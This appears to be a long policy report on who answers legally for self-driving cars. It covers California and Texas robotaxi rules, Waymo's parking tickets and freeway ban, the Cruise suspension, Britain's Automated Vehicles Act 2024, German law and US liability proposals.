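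Governor Gavin Newsom signed Cortese's bill, SB 1246, on 30 September 2026, as SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports. It adds financial penalties, payable to the local jurisdiction, for an automated vehicle that blocks first responders for more than 30 minutes during an emergency. IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) puts the maximum at $10,000 and dates the law's new requirements for operator support to 2028. That maximum is far more than a traffic fine, but 30 minutes is a long time in an emergency, and the grass-fire incident that helped to justify the bill might not have triggered the penalty. A company can also avoid paying by getting staff to a stuck car faster instead of improving the software, though for a fire crew this may be almost as good as a car that doesn't get stuck.

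Texas names the software as the operator, but it too has put the duties that require planning on a company. *What happens when driverless cars break the law?* (DeGeurin, 2026) recounts that as many as five Waymo cars blocked police and emergency crews on their way to a shooting in Austin. EMS1 (2026) reports in *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* that the state's new rules require licensing and emergency response plans, and strengthen its oversight of fleets.

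### San Francisco's parking tickets

Parking tickets provide the best public record of how fines affect a driving system. They attach to the vehicle, so robotaxi companies received them long before they were cited for moving violations. Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) first reported the figures for San Francisco, using data from the city's transport agency. Waymo's cars received 4,178 tickets there in 2025 and another 4,131 by mid-July 2026. The fines for these 8,309 tickets totaled $957,008, or about $115 each. In all of 2024, the company received 589 tickets.

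A larger fleet explains much of the increase, but probably not all of it. Waymo had about 300 cars available to the public in San Francisco in 2024, according to Gizmodo. Its Bay Area fleet had more than 800 cars in August 2025 and more than 1,200 a year later, according to Gazetteer SF. Dividing the tickets by these figures gives roughly two per car in 2024, five in 2025 and an annual rate of six in 2026. This calculation is crude because the later fleets also served places outside the city. Each car may also have carried more passengers, and parking officers may have enforced the rules more strictly. Still, if fines had led to software that parked more legally, the rate per car should have fallen.

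Electrek's *Waymo racked up 8,300+ SF parking tickets and nearly $1M in fines* (2026) reports 577 tickets at a single address near Fisherman's Wharf, 369 at another close by and 288 on one street in the Financial District, together about 15% of the total. A human who got a ticket at the same kerb every week would eventually stop parking there, and a company can stop its whole fleet from parking there by removing the location from its list of pick-up points. Waymo told Electrek that it pays its tickets like any other driver and that its system learns from every mile.

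Safety researcher Phil Koopman's explanation is that "the amount of money for a ticket is nothing to Waymo." At the 2026 rate, fines come to about $2 per car per day, and one fare would cover that several times over.

Mario Herger (2026), who writes a blog sympathetic to robotaxis, offers a different explanation. *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* argues that San Francisco has so little free kerb that a taxi often cannot find a legal spot within a reasonable walk of the passenger. Waymo similarly told The Washington Times that a car will typically stop in a restricted zone if the alternatives are a busy road or a place far from the rider's destination. Figures from Austin partly support this. The Next Web's *Waymo keeps parking in tow-away zones in Austin* counts only 83 parking citations there since 2024, totalling $9,325, for a fleet that InsideEVs puts at roughly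 200 cars. But 64 of the 83 were for stopping in tow-away zones, and that repetition looks more like a fault in the system than a shortage of space.

If Waymo's account is right, many of these tickets do not reflect errors. The software weighs a short illegal stop against a longer walk or a riskier place to get out, and chooses the illegal stop, as Waymo designed it to. This serves the passenger but forces a bus or cyclist to go round the car. The $115 fine works as a price for the stop, which the company has evidently decided to pay. Some of these stops may be safer than the alternatives and others merely more convenient, but the figures cannot distinguish them because they do not include what else the car could have done. They are also a poor guide to how a driving system would respond to fines for running red lights, because Waymo has much stronger reasons than a $115 ticket to obey that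 law.

### Taking away the permit

A permit gives the regulator far more power, as Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, found in 2023. On 2 October a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Three weeks later the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits because it had concluded that the cars were not safe for public use and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Officials complained in particular that Cruise had not told them about the dragging when they first met to discuss the crash.

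Cruise faced fines in 2024, mostly for withholding information. It paid $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, agreed to a $1.5 million penalty from NHTSA for incomplete crash reports, and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report to federal investigators. The fines totaled about $2.1 million, a small sum for General Motors. The suspension, however, ended Cruise's driverless service in its home city, and the company soon stopped driverless operations everywhere. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

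Within weeks of the suspension, Cruise issued a software recall to stop its cars from pulling over after a crash like that one. The recall also followed a serious injury, intense publicity and a federal investigation, so it is hard to say how much losing the permit contributed. Cruise did not return to driverless commercial service, so there is no record of whether its cars would have driven better. The clearer lesson is that regulators depended on Cruise's account of what its car had done, and the company gave them an incomplete one when its permit was at risk. A company that receives a notice marked for priority review will face the same temptation.

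Regulators will also hesitate to close down a whole service. The April 2026 regulations let the DMV impose narrower limits on a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or driving conditions, and it soon imposed such limits on Waymo. On 18 May, Waymo cars drove into active construction zones on freeways. The company stopped its freeway rides, filed a recall and resumed the rides later in the year. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame where roadworks were under way. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that another Waymo car tried the next day to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

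The DMV barred Waymo from running driverless vehicles on California's freeways from 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes a department spokesperson who called the repeated entries into construction zones "an imminent hazard to public safety" and said they had continued despite restrictions and corrective action after May. The order covers the permits for both commercial service and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). It is unclear whether police notices played any part in the decision.

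Waymo answered that the Burlingame incident had caused no injuries or collisions, and it described the episodes as largely isolated. It also says it has 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Both sides may be right. A system can crash less often than people do overall and still respond dangerously to traffic cones, so its average crash rate may understate the risk to a road worker standing behind them.

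Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that within a week of the order, the company had also suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. California has no authority in those cities. Waymo may have wanted to avoid similar orders elsewhere, or concluded that software unfit for California's freeways was also unfit for those in other states. Thousands of parking tickets have not led to comparable changes in its operations.

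A pause limits where the software drives without changing how it drives. The May restrictions and the recall were supposed to fix the construction-zone problem and evidently did not, so the November order alone doesn't prove that the next fix will work. But the conditions for lifting the order demand more than a fine would, because Waymo must prove to the DMV that its system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The department has set no date for a decision. According to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), the company plans to keep testing on freeways in the meantime with a "trained autonomous specialist" in the car.

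## Making a company or a person answer for automated driving

Britain has tried to settle who answers for self-driving cars before they go on sale. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* splits the driver's job between the person in the driving seat, who keeps some of a driver's duties, and one or two companies, which answer for how the car drives. It does not make software the driver.

The design comes from a four-year review by the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission, two independent bodies that advise on law reform. Their report, *Automated Vehicles* (2022), draws on research into what it calls the "problem of passivity". People find it harder to monitor a task than to do it, and they respond poorly to events once their attention has wandered. The Commissions concluded that the law should not blame people for missing a hazard when it has allowed them to stop watching the road. Most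 of the Act is not yet in force, so no court has applied this arrangement to a real crash.

### The self-driving test

The transport secretary can authorise a vehicle only if it passes the "self-driving test" in section 1. The vehicle must have a feature meant to let it travel autonomously, and must be capable of doing so safely and legally. It travels autonomously if equipment controls its motion and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings so that they can intervene immediately. A system that needs this monitoring therefore fails, however well it drives. The test applies to particular places and conditions, so the same car could pass on motorways and fail in towns.

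A car can pass without being perfect, because "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic rules and "safely" means to an acceptably safe standard. Ministers must set out that standard in a statement of safety principles. Section 2 requires them to aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for roads that are safer overall than they would be without automated vehicles.

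*Automated vehicles* (2026), the UK government's consultation on the draft principles, points out that a careful and competent driver is better than the average one, since the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. The draft looks at five kinds of behaviour: controlling the vehicle, anticipating and reacting to hazards, obeying traffic rules, dealing with other road users and adapting to road conditions. It does not set a numerical standard. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete benchmark for automated lane-keeping, a driver good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

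The Commissions left the required level of safety to ministers because they thought it was a political question. People who answered their consultation had suggested that automated driving should improve on human driving by anywhere from 5% to 75%. The government rejected a standard above "careful and competent", partly because nobody had defined a higher one that it could measure. But it also admits that no clear definition of careful and competent driving has emerged, which weakens that reason. Its other reason is that a higher standard would go beyond a draft United Nations regulation and delay cars that might save lives.

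Testing specific behaviours is more likely than measuring an average crash rate to expose a weakness such as Waymo's trouble with roadworks. But the government also assumes that cars that behave well in tests will make the roads safer overall. It cites Waymo's research, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles in the United States. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee is unconvinced that such results will carry over to London's streets. As a later check, section 38 of the Act requires the transport secretary to monitor how authorised vehicles perform and publish a report every year.

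### Two companies with different jobs

Under section 6, every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity at all times. The entity has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle keeps passing the self-driving test. It must be of good repute, financially sound and competent to do the job, and a public register will name it. The Commissions expected it to be the manufacturer or developer that puts the vehicle forward, but the Act requires only a "person" and leaves the detailed conditions to regulations.

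Some vehicles will have what the Act calls "no-user-in-charge" features, which need no human on board who can take over. Anyone inside is a passenger. A licensed operator must oversee each journey, and section 12 makes it generally responsible for detecting and responding to problems. If a robotaxi stalls in front of a fire station, the operator has to deal with it. Once section 53 is in force, using an empty car without an authorised feature and a licensed operator will be a crime, punishable by up to life imprisonment if the car kills someone.

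The self-driving entity is responsible for the driving, and the operator is responsible for the journey. A single firm can take on both roles, and the Department for Transport promises an integrated scheme for such firms in *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025).

The roles will sometimes overlap. Suppose an operator fails to clean its cars' sensors as required, and a car with a dirty camera runs a red light. If the operator's failure "wholly caused" the violation, the regulator cannot penalise the self-driving entity. But good software might have detected the dirty camera and prevented the car from driving. In that case, the operator's failure was only part of the cause, and the regulator can pursue both companies.

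### What happens when the car breaks a traffic rule

Software cannot commit an offence, so section 44 compares the vehicle with a human driver. A vehicle "commits a traffic infraction" if, with an authorised feature engaged, it does something that would be an offence or incur a penalty charge if an individual were in control. The regulator must assume that nothing can be proved about the hypothetical driver's state of mind. This excludes offences that depend on intent but includes speeding and running a red light, which don't require a guilty mind. Unlike Texas, Britain can therefore hold software to the traffic rules without giving it a legal role.

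The regulator can respond to an infraction with three kinds of notice to the self-driving entity:

- A compliance notice (section 34) orders the company to take steps that make similar infractions less likely in all the authorised vehicles it is responsible for.
- A redress notice (section 35) orders it to make up for the loss, damage, inconvenience or even annoyance that the infraction caused to other road users.
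- A monetary penalty (section 36) is a fine, up to a maximum that regulations will set and may base on the turnover of the company and its affiliates.

The compliance notice is the most useful of these for changing how the car drives, because it can require a software correction across the whole fleet. A company that ignores it can receive a fine that grows each day. British fines may also be linked to turnover, so unlike an American traffic ticket, they could be large enough to affect a big company's decisions, though nobody will know until the regulations exist.

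Under section 8, the transport secretary can also change, suspend or withdraw the authorisation without the company's consent after a single traffic infraction. A suspicion is enough for a temporary suspension during an inquiry. Because an authorisation can cover a whole type of vehicle, one car running a red light could legally lead to every car of that model being stopped from driving itself. That would usually be an overreaction, and the self-driving test allows for some infractions. A more likely response to a fault like Waymo's would be to bar the feature from motorways.

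None of this makes the company guilty of a driving offence. The Commissions wanted the regulator and the company to treat bad driving by software as a regulatory matter, and to focus on understanding what went wrong and using that to improve safety.

### Why misleading the regulator is a crime

Under section 24, the company commits an offence if it gives the regulator false or misleading information relevant to safety, or fails to provide such information when the regulator has required it. Information is relevant to safety if it would affect a reasonable observer's view of how safely the vehicle is likely to travel. The company has a defence if it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. Anyone who destroys or alters such information to keep it from the regulator also commits an offence.

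The Commissions called this a duty of candour and recommended it because the whole system of safety checks depends on what companies disclose. For example, they wanted the self-driving entity to explain why the time it had chosen for an occupant to resume driving was long enough, and the regulator to evaluate the explanation. If the company hid trials in which people took twice as long to respond, the regulator might approve a dangerous design, and examining the finished car would not reveal the problem. Cruise's incomplete account of its 2023 crash shows that companies can be tempted to withhold information.

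The basic offence carries up to five years in prison. Section 25 raises the maximum to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone. Since a company cannot go to prison, sections 26 and 27 extend liability to individuals. The regulator can require a company to nominate someone to be responsible for its information, and that person is also guilty of the company's offence unless they took all reasonable precautions. A senior manager who consented to the offence or connived in it is guilty too.

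The Act also makes it less risky for an engineer to admit a mistake, such as one in the braking software, than to hide it. The regulator can require a company to send an engineer for interview, and prosecutors generally cannot use the engineer's answers against that engineer. This protection does not apply if the engineer is prosecuted for lying to the regulator or withholding information.

Under this arrangement, if a company discloses everything and its car still kills a pedestrian, there may be nobody to convict, though a human who drove the same way might have gone to prison. The Commissions heard that the public wants the law to treat deaths from bad driving as crimes, and is unlikely to accept equally bad driving from a machine. Prosecutors could still charge the company with corporate manslaughter, but they would have to prove a gross failure in how its senior managers ran it. A bereaved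 family may find a compliance notice a poor substitute for a trial, even if the notice does more to prevent further deaths.

### The person in the driving seat

Many cars will drive themselves for only part of a journey. While an authorised self-driving feature is engaged, the person who is in a position to take control but is not controlling the car is the "user-in-charge". This person would no longer be a driver, according to both the Commissions and a government description reproduced in Parallel Parliament (2025).

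Under section 49 of the Act, the user-in-charge still counts as the driver for the purposes of any enactment, but section 47 gives them immunity from offences arising from the way the vehicle drives. They can't be prosecuted if the car speeds or changes lanes without signalling, but they keep the rest of a driver's duties, including arranging insurance, checking loads and making sure that children wear seat belts, according to the Law Commission's *Legal reforms to allow safe introduction of automated vehicles announced*. The immunity does not cover their own condition or qualifications, so they must still be sober and hold a licence.

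By keeping the word "driver", Parliament avoided rewriting every traffic law that uses it. Ministers can also make regulations to clarify how older laws apply. Section 49 protects the user-in-charge from unfair blame by attributing the car's behaviour to them only if they caused it. The immunity covers offences and penalty charges but not compensation, which the insurer must pay first under a 2018 act.

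The user-in-charge can look away from the road but has to stay ready to take over. The Commissions recommended banning sleep and allowing screens only if they switch off when the car signals the user to take over. Section 54 adds an offence for using a car in a dangerous state. It applies if the danger would have been obvious to a careful and competent user when they engaged the feature, for instance because a wheel was coming loose.

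### A handover, second by second

The law is most complicated when the car gives control back. The car issues a "transition demand" for the user-in-charge to take over within a set period. The Act does not specify the length of that period. The Commissions found no clear evidence on how long people need, though some reviews suggested that 10 seconds might be adequate. The government later proposed a minimum interval, according to *Shaping the future of automated vehicles*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May.

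Suppose a man's car has an authorised feature for motorways with a 10-second transition period.

| Time | Event | Who answers for the driving? |
|---|---|---|
| 8:00:00 | He joins the motorway, steering himself | He does, as an ordinary driver |
| 8:02:00 | He engages the feature and opens a book | The self-driving entity |
| 8:20:00 | The car breaks the speed limit | The self-driving entity |
| 8:31:00 | The car meets roadworks it cannot handle and issues a transition demand | The self-driving entity |
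| 8:31:10 | The period ends, a further alert sounds, and he is still reading | He loses his immunity for what happens next, with one exception |
| 8:31:14 | The car crashes | It depends on what the car did after 8:31:10 |

During those 10 seconds, the car must keep driving safely and legally. If it hits a barrier at 8:31:06, the man is still immune, but under Alabama's statute responsibility could already have passed to him.

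If nobody has taken over by 8:31:10, the car must still respond safely. The Commissions expected it at least to come to a controlled stop in its lane. If it breaches this requirement by swerving into the next lane, section 48 restores the man's immunity and the company answers for the crash. If the car stops as required and a lorry runs into it, he has no immunity, but he is not automatically guilty. The law treats him as a driver who was reading while the car was signalling him to take over, and a prosecutor would have to show that this amounted to an offence, such as careless driving.

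He might also have taken the wheel at 8:31:08 and found the car going too fast to avoid the cones. He would then be an ordinary driver again, but section 47 would still protect him from the consequences of what the car did earlier, unless his driving after the handover fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver. Without that protection, it could be legally safer for him not to take the wheel.

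If the man is prosecuted, section 51 requires him to prove that he was the user-in-charge at the time and that the transition period had not ended. The best evidence of both will usually be the car's own records. The company may hold these, and it could face sanctions if they show that its system was responsible. The Act allows regulations to make companies collect and share data, and whether the immunity works in practice will depend partly on how well those regulations are written. If he argues that the car failed to deal safely with his inaction, he needs only enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

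The remaining exceptions in section 48 mostly concern a person's own decisions. The user-in-charge can still be prosecuted for where the car is parked if they chose to leave it, or for an unpaid toll. They also lose their immunity if they deliberately tamper with the car so that the feature works outside the places and conditions it is authorised for, or if they know that someone else has done so.

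A police officer's instruction can pass from car to human in a similar way. Section 57 lets an officer signal to the car's equipment as they would to a driver. The car can respond by immediately issuing a transition demand and relaying the instruction to the user-in-charge. The instruction binds the user-in-charge when they take control or when the transition period ends, whichever comes first.

### Germany's human driver and technical supervisor

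Germany also expects a person to take over from some automated systems, but its law requires more of that person. Under its Road Traffic Act, since 2017, someone who activates a highly or fully automated driving function and uses it to control the car is still a driver, even when they aren't steering. The driver may turn their attention away from the traffic but must stay alert enough to resume control without delay. They must do so when the system prompts them to, or when obvious circumstances show that the function can no longer be used as intended.

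The second duty is the main difference from Britain. If a tyre bursts and the car issues no demand to take over, a German driver may still have to notice and do so. The Commissions rejected this approach because even fully attentive drivers often fail to cope with a burst tyre. They also rejected a French rule that requires users to respond to emergency vehicles, since a user might be deaf or listening to loud music. German law also lacks a general immunity like section 47. Traffic offences there generally require intent or negligence, so an accused driver would have to rely on having behaved as the statute allows.

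In 2021, Germany changed its law again to cover cars that need no driver within an approved area. The statute describes these vehicles as performing the driving task without a person driving, so it assigns no one the role of driver and divides up the driver's duties. To get technical approval, a vehicle must be able to obey the traffic rules addressed to drivers. The vehicle's keeper must maintain it and arrange for a "technical supervisor", a human who can switch off the driving function and approve manoeuvres from a distance. The manufacturer's duties include assessing risks to the vehicle's electronic systems.

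The technical supervisor does not have to watch the road continuously. The car contacts them when it needs a decision, such as whether to cross a solid line to get round a broken-down lorry. This is a more realistic job than monitoring software for hours, but the supervisor still depends on the car to detect problems, and it may drive into a construction zone without alerting them.

### The Vienna Convention's missing driver

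Both countries belong to the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. Article 34 bis, in force since July 2022, allows for empty robotaxis by treating this requirement as met while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with domestic technical rules, any applicable international ones, and domestic law on how the vehicle may operate.

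The article only removes a treaty objection, so each country can decide who answers for the car. It does not name the software or anyone else as the driver. It has effect only in the territory where the domestic rules apply, so German approval of a driverless shuttle does not oblige France to let it in. The United States is not a party to the convention, so its states never needed the article.

### An American proposal to name the company

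In 2019, the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes for US states to adopt, proposed putting a company in the driver's role. Its Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act calls this company an "automated driving provider". A company volunteers by declaring to the state which automated vehicles it will answer for. To qualify, it must have played a substantial part in developing an automated driving system, submitted a safety assessment to NHTSA, or registered with NHTSA as a manufacturer. The provider is responsible for traffic violations when one of the declared vehicles drives itself. A state could refuse to register an automated vehicle that had no provider.

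This would have given Florida's police someone to ticket and spared private owners in Texas from paying for the software's mistakes.

The US model act and the British act both make a company answerable for automated driving. The model act treats the provider as the driver, so the provider faces penalties written for drivers. Under the British act, the self-driving entity is a regulated company and is never the driver. The regulator can order it to correct its software, fine it on a different scale or withdraw its authorisation. Britain therefore needs a regulator with enough staff and expertise to use those powers, whereas a US state could apply the model act with its existing police and courts.

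### What is in force in Britain

Most of the British scheme has yet to take effect. In the text of the UK Parliament's Act as revised to 11 June 2026, the provisions on authorisation, self-driving entities, sanctions and users-in-charge had not yet commenced, and no later order appears to have brought them into force. Two smaller changes took effect on 1 January 2026, extending existing offences of tampering with vehicles and fitting unsuitable parts to cover software.

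Most of Part 5, which creates permits for automated passenger services, took effect on 15 May 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93* lists the exceptions, which include the section on civil sanctions for breaking the permit rules. The government grants the permits, but Transport for London must consent before a taxi-like service can start in London. According to the London Assembly's committee, no fully driverless passenger service had launched in Europe as of October.

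From 7 January 2027, companies may use words such as "self-driving" and "driverless" in marketing to British users only for vehicles that the government has listed or authorised as able to drive themselves, as Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) explains. This supports the distinction the Commissions wanted between systems that need watching and those that don't, because a driver who misunderstands an advert may stop watching a car that needs it.

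The government cannot authorise any vehicle until the statement of safety principles takes effect, and the statement needs Parliament's approval. Lightwood (2026), in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, told Parliament that ministers would submit it in 2027. Beyond the Vote (2026), which summarises parliamentary correspondence, reports that the government expects the full framework by late 2027.

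In the meantime, Britain's robotaxis still have human drivers. On 3 September 2026, Uber and Wayve, a British developer of driving software, began carrying paying passengers in London. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, reports that they used the older licensing rules for private hire cars instead of the new permits. A licensed driver must sit behind the wheel, ready to intervene, and remains legally responsible even while the software is driving. No company had completed even the first stage of the new permit process in London. The law therefore still relies on a person to supervise the software, which the Commissions warned people do badly, although a trained driver with their hands close to the wheel will probably do it better than a commuter who is reading.

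## Who pays after a crash: a careless driver or a defective product

A person injured by an automated car needs a defendant or insurer who can pay her, because fines and permits do not compensate her. American law gives her two main ways to seek that money. She can treat the software as a driver and argue that it drove carelessly, or treat it as a product and argue that it was defective. The same company may pay either way, but she has to prove very different things.

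State laws that treat the software as the driver do not usually let a crash victim sue over the software's careless driving, because most make it the driver only under traffic and vehicle laws. The victim can already sue a company for its own negligence, such as skipping safety tests or leaving sensors dirty. But then she has to prove what its staff did wrong, which may be much harder than proving that the car drove badly.

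In a product liability claim, what the victim must prove depends largely on the type of defect. *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (Abraham and Rabin, 2018) gives the example of a Level 3 car that should alert a human to take back control before a hazard. If the alert fails to work as designed, the car has a manufacturing defect and its maker is strictly liable. If the developer never designed the software to recognise that hazard, the victim may have to prove a design defect, usually by showing that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the crash. Many mistakes by driving software are likely to be design problems, because the software is running as its developer released it.

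### One pedestrian, two lawsuits

Suppose a robotaxi turns right at dusk and hits a woman crossing with the walk signal. She breaks a leg, and her medical bills and lost wages total $60,000.

| | Software as driver | Software as product |
|---|---|---|
| What she must prove | A careful driver would have seen her and stopped | A feasible, safer design would have avoided the crash |
| Main evidence | Video, signal timing, witnesses | Sensor logs, code, training data, test records |
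| Experts | Perhaps a crash investigator | Specialists in sensors and machine learning |
| Cost | Close to that of an ordinary car-crash claim | Possibly more than the claim is worth |
| Likely defendant | Whoever the law makes answer for the software's driving | The developer, the carmaker or a parts supplier |

In the first lawsuit, it doesn't matter why the software failed to stop. A jury can watch the video and decide whether a careful driver would have waited, as it would if a human had been driving. The doctrine of negligence per se would also help the plaintiff, because the car broke the rule on giving way.

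In a product defect case, the injured woman's experts have to find the cause of the crash and propose a fix. They might conclude that the low sun hid her from the cameras and that another type of sensor would have detected her. The company could reply that the extra sensor would have made the car brake for harmless objects and get hit from behind. The jury would then have to decide which side is right about the engineering trade-off.

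Abraham and Rabin expect such trials to become "needlessly contentious and costly" as driving systems grow more complex. If a developer keeps retraining its software, it is hard to establish which alternative design was available on the day of the crash, and the developer may claim that the details are trade secrets. But they acknowledge that the car's recordings could make the cause of some accidents easier to find.

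A company might well settle either lawsuit if a video clearly shows what happened. But its offer will depend on what the victim could prove at trial, and a lawyer working for a share of $60,000 cannot spend $100,000 on experts to prove a defect. Suing over a defective product is more practical for a victim with catastrophic injuries, whose claim is large enough to pay for the investigation.

The 2023 Cruise crash could have supported a claim for careless driving or for a defective product. The car hit a woman and drove on with her underneath, which a careful driver would not have done. Cruise's recall of 950 vehicles pointed to a defect. *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on tracing blame for harm done by AI, calls the crash a classic case for negligence and product liability, but warns that negligence law loses its usual focus when there is no human driver.

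### The computer driver proposal

In *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), law professor William Widen and safety researcher Philip Koopman propose that legislatures create a new legal category, the "computer driver". If the software's negligent driving caused a loss, the victim could bring a negligence claim against the manufacturer of the driving system.

*Liability Rules for Automated Vehicle* (Widen and Koopman, 2024) supplies statutory wording for a test under which a computer driver is negligent if it fails to match the care expected of an attentive and unimpaired human driver in similar circumstances. Koopman adds on the blog Safe Autonomy (2023) that the comparison is with a reasonable driver, not an average one. He thinks the manufacturer should pay because it is the party that needs an incentive to build safe systems.

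The manufacturer would be in much the same position as a delivery company whose employee drives carelessly. The company pays even if it hired, trained and supervised the employee well. A manufacturer would likewise pay if its car drove through a red light and hit someone, even if its engineers had all done careful work. The proposal therefore uses negligence to judge the driving but makes the manufacturer strictly liable for the result.

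Treating the software as a driver also preserves more of existing law. For example, a pedestrian who stepped out without looking would still have her compensation reduced. Authority over driving could move from the states to the federal government if the software counted only as equipment, and Widen and Koopman think treating it as a driver would prevent that.

Under their draft, the human also could not legally be at fault during part of the takeover period, so a manufacturer could not reduce the compensation it owed by blaming someone who had two seconds to react. The British transition period gives similar protection against prosecution, whereas this rule concerns compensation.

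In *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, submitted to a US House subcommittee, Koopman (2023) argued that product liability should be a last resort and that a person hit by a car that ran a red light should have another option. He wanted Congress to give computer drivers the same duty of care as human drivers and let the states apply their own liability law.

A human driver with a clean thirty-year record still has to pay if she runs a stop sign and hits someone. Developers may object that a system much safer than people should not have to pay every time it makes a human mistake. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) gives the counterexample of a hypothetical fleet that cuts pedestrian deaths by 90%, but whose remaining victims all die because its cars roll through stop signs. Each of those deaths still results from driving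 that would make a human liable.

### Two objections to the computer driver

The proposal may be unnecessary. Reason Foundation's *Missouri should not create special liability rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026), testimony from a libertarian think tank, argues that courts can probably adapt existing liability law to automated driving and that nobody has shown that law to be inadequate. It recommends that legislatures wait until litigation exposes a gap. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) also argues that negligence and product liability already provide the basic tools, but it concedes that fault may be hard to assign in some crashes, especially when nobody can find a single design flaw. It cites a negligence suit against General Motors by a motorcyclist hit by a self-driving test car, in which the role of the human safety driver was in dispute.

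Waiting for litigation could leave the problem out of court judgments, because the people most likely to go uncompensated have claims too small to justify a product case and may never sue. But insurers may pay many of these claims without asking for proof of a defect, which would make the gap in liability less important than assumed in the proposal. There does not seem to be good public evidence on how often insurers do this.

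The other objection is that a human benchmark is too low. *Ten Times Safer*, an essay in the newsletter Changing Lanes, points out that human driving killed more than 40,000 people in the United States in 2023. The essay would require automated driving to be about ten times safer overall, and no worse than human driving in any of the conditions it is designed for.

This criticism also has some force in individual crashes. Suppose a child runs out from between parked cars. An attentive human might take more than a second to react, too long to avoid hitting him, so a computer driver that also hit him would not be negligent. Yet a car with better sensors might have detected him earlier and stopped. The family would then need to bring a product defect claim, arguing that the manufacturer should have built that car. Even if computer drivers were ten times safer on average, a court would still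 have to decide whether this child's injury deserves compensation.

### Making manufacturers pay without proof of fault

Abraham and Rabin propose eventually replacing negligence and product-defect claims for highly automated cars with "manufacturer enterprise responsibility". The scheme is modelled on workers' compensation, under which employers pay for injuries at work whether or not anyone was careless. Manufacturers of Level 4 and 5 vehicles would finance a national fund to pay for any bodily injury "arising out of the operation" of one.

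The woman on the crossing would not have to prove that the car drove badly or that a better design existed. The fund would cover her medical bills and lost wages, with sums set by a schedule for substantial pain and suffering. In return, she would lose the right to sue over a defect. The scheme would not cover property damage, or injuries caused by an owner's negligence, such as failing to install a software update, though the fund would have to prove that negligence. It would also exclude rare cases in which the victim caused the accident, for example by stepping directly in front of a car.

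Supporters of making manufacturers pay argue that the occupants of a fully automated car have no control over how it drives. A manufacturer can compare the cost of a safety feature with the cost of the injuries it would prevent. Having to pay also gives it a reason to research how to prevent accidents that nobody yet knows how to avoid, since a negligence rule would normally excuse it from paying for them. Because the price of the car would include the cost of its accidents, a more dangerous model should cost more.

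David Vladeck, another legal scholar, had earlier proposed strict liability shared by the vehicle manufacturer and the makers of its components. Abraham and Rabin think the manufacturer alone can pay the victim and then divide the cost with its suppliers by contract. Their approach is simpler for victims, and a carmaker can bargain with a software supplier far more easily than an injured pedestrian can work out which of them was at fault.

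They are more critical of Mark Geistfeld, who would protect a manufacturer from design-defect claims if tests showed its cars to be at least twice as safe as conventional ones and it warned buyers of the remaining risks. If automation can prevent 80% or 90% of accidents, as some forecasts suggested, being twice as safe is an easy target. Also, under product law, a design is not normally judged against one that it has made obsolete. For example, a chainsaw's guard can be defective even if the saw is twice as safe as one with no guard.

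The fund would start only when 25% of registered vehicles in the United States were at Level 4 or 5, and current robotaxi fleets are far below that share. Until then, Abraham and Rabin would keep the existing law, so their scheme wouldn't help people injured by early systems. Under the scheme, some badly injured people would also receive less than a jury might have awarded them. Manufacturers could object that paying for every accident would discourage them from developing safer cars, but Abraham and Rabin expect the potential profits to outweigh that cost, which should be more predictable than the cost of lawsuits.

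### Tennessee protects owners, and Missouri considered charging them

PocketLaw's *Liability for Accidents Involving an Ads-Operated Vehicle* reproduces a Tennessee provision that goes further than the usual deeming clause. The provision treats a fully engaged driving system as the driver when a court decides whether the vehicle's owner or lessee is liable for an injury. This rule applies only if the system is "operated reasonably" and in line with the manufacturer's instructions and warnings.

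A private owner can therefore argue that the software was driving. The provision preserves existing product liability and common law, but it does not make the manufacturer pay when the software drives carelessly. In Tennessee, calling the software a driver thus mainly gives the owner a defence, and a pedestrian hit by a privately owned car may still have to prove a defect.

The Missouri House of Representatives' *House Committee Substitute for House Bill Nos. 2069 & 2208* would have deemed an engaged system a driver for both traffic compliance and civil liability. Courts would have judged its driving against that of "a careful and prudent driver" in similar circumstances. The owner of a fully autonomous vehicle would have been responsible for any resulting liability. The bill expressly stated that this did not make the system a legal person.

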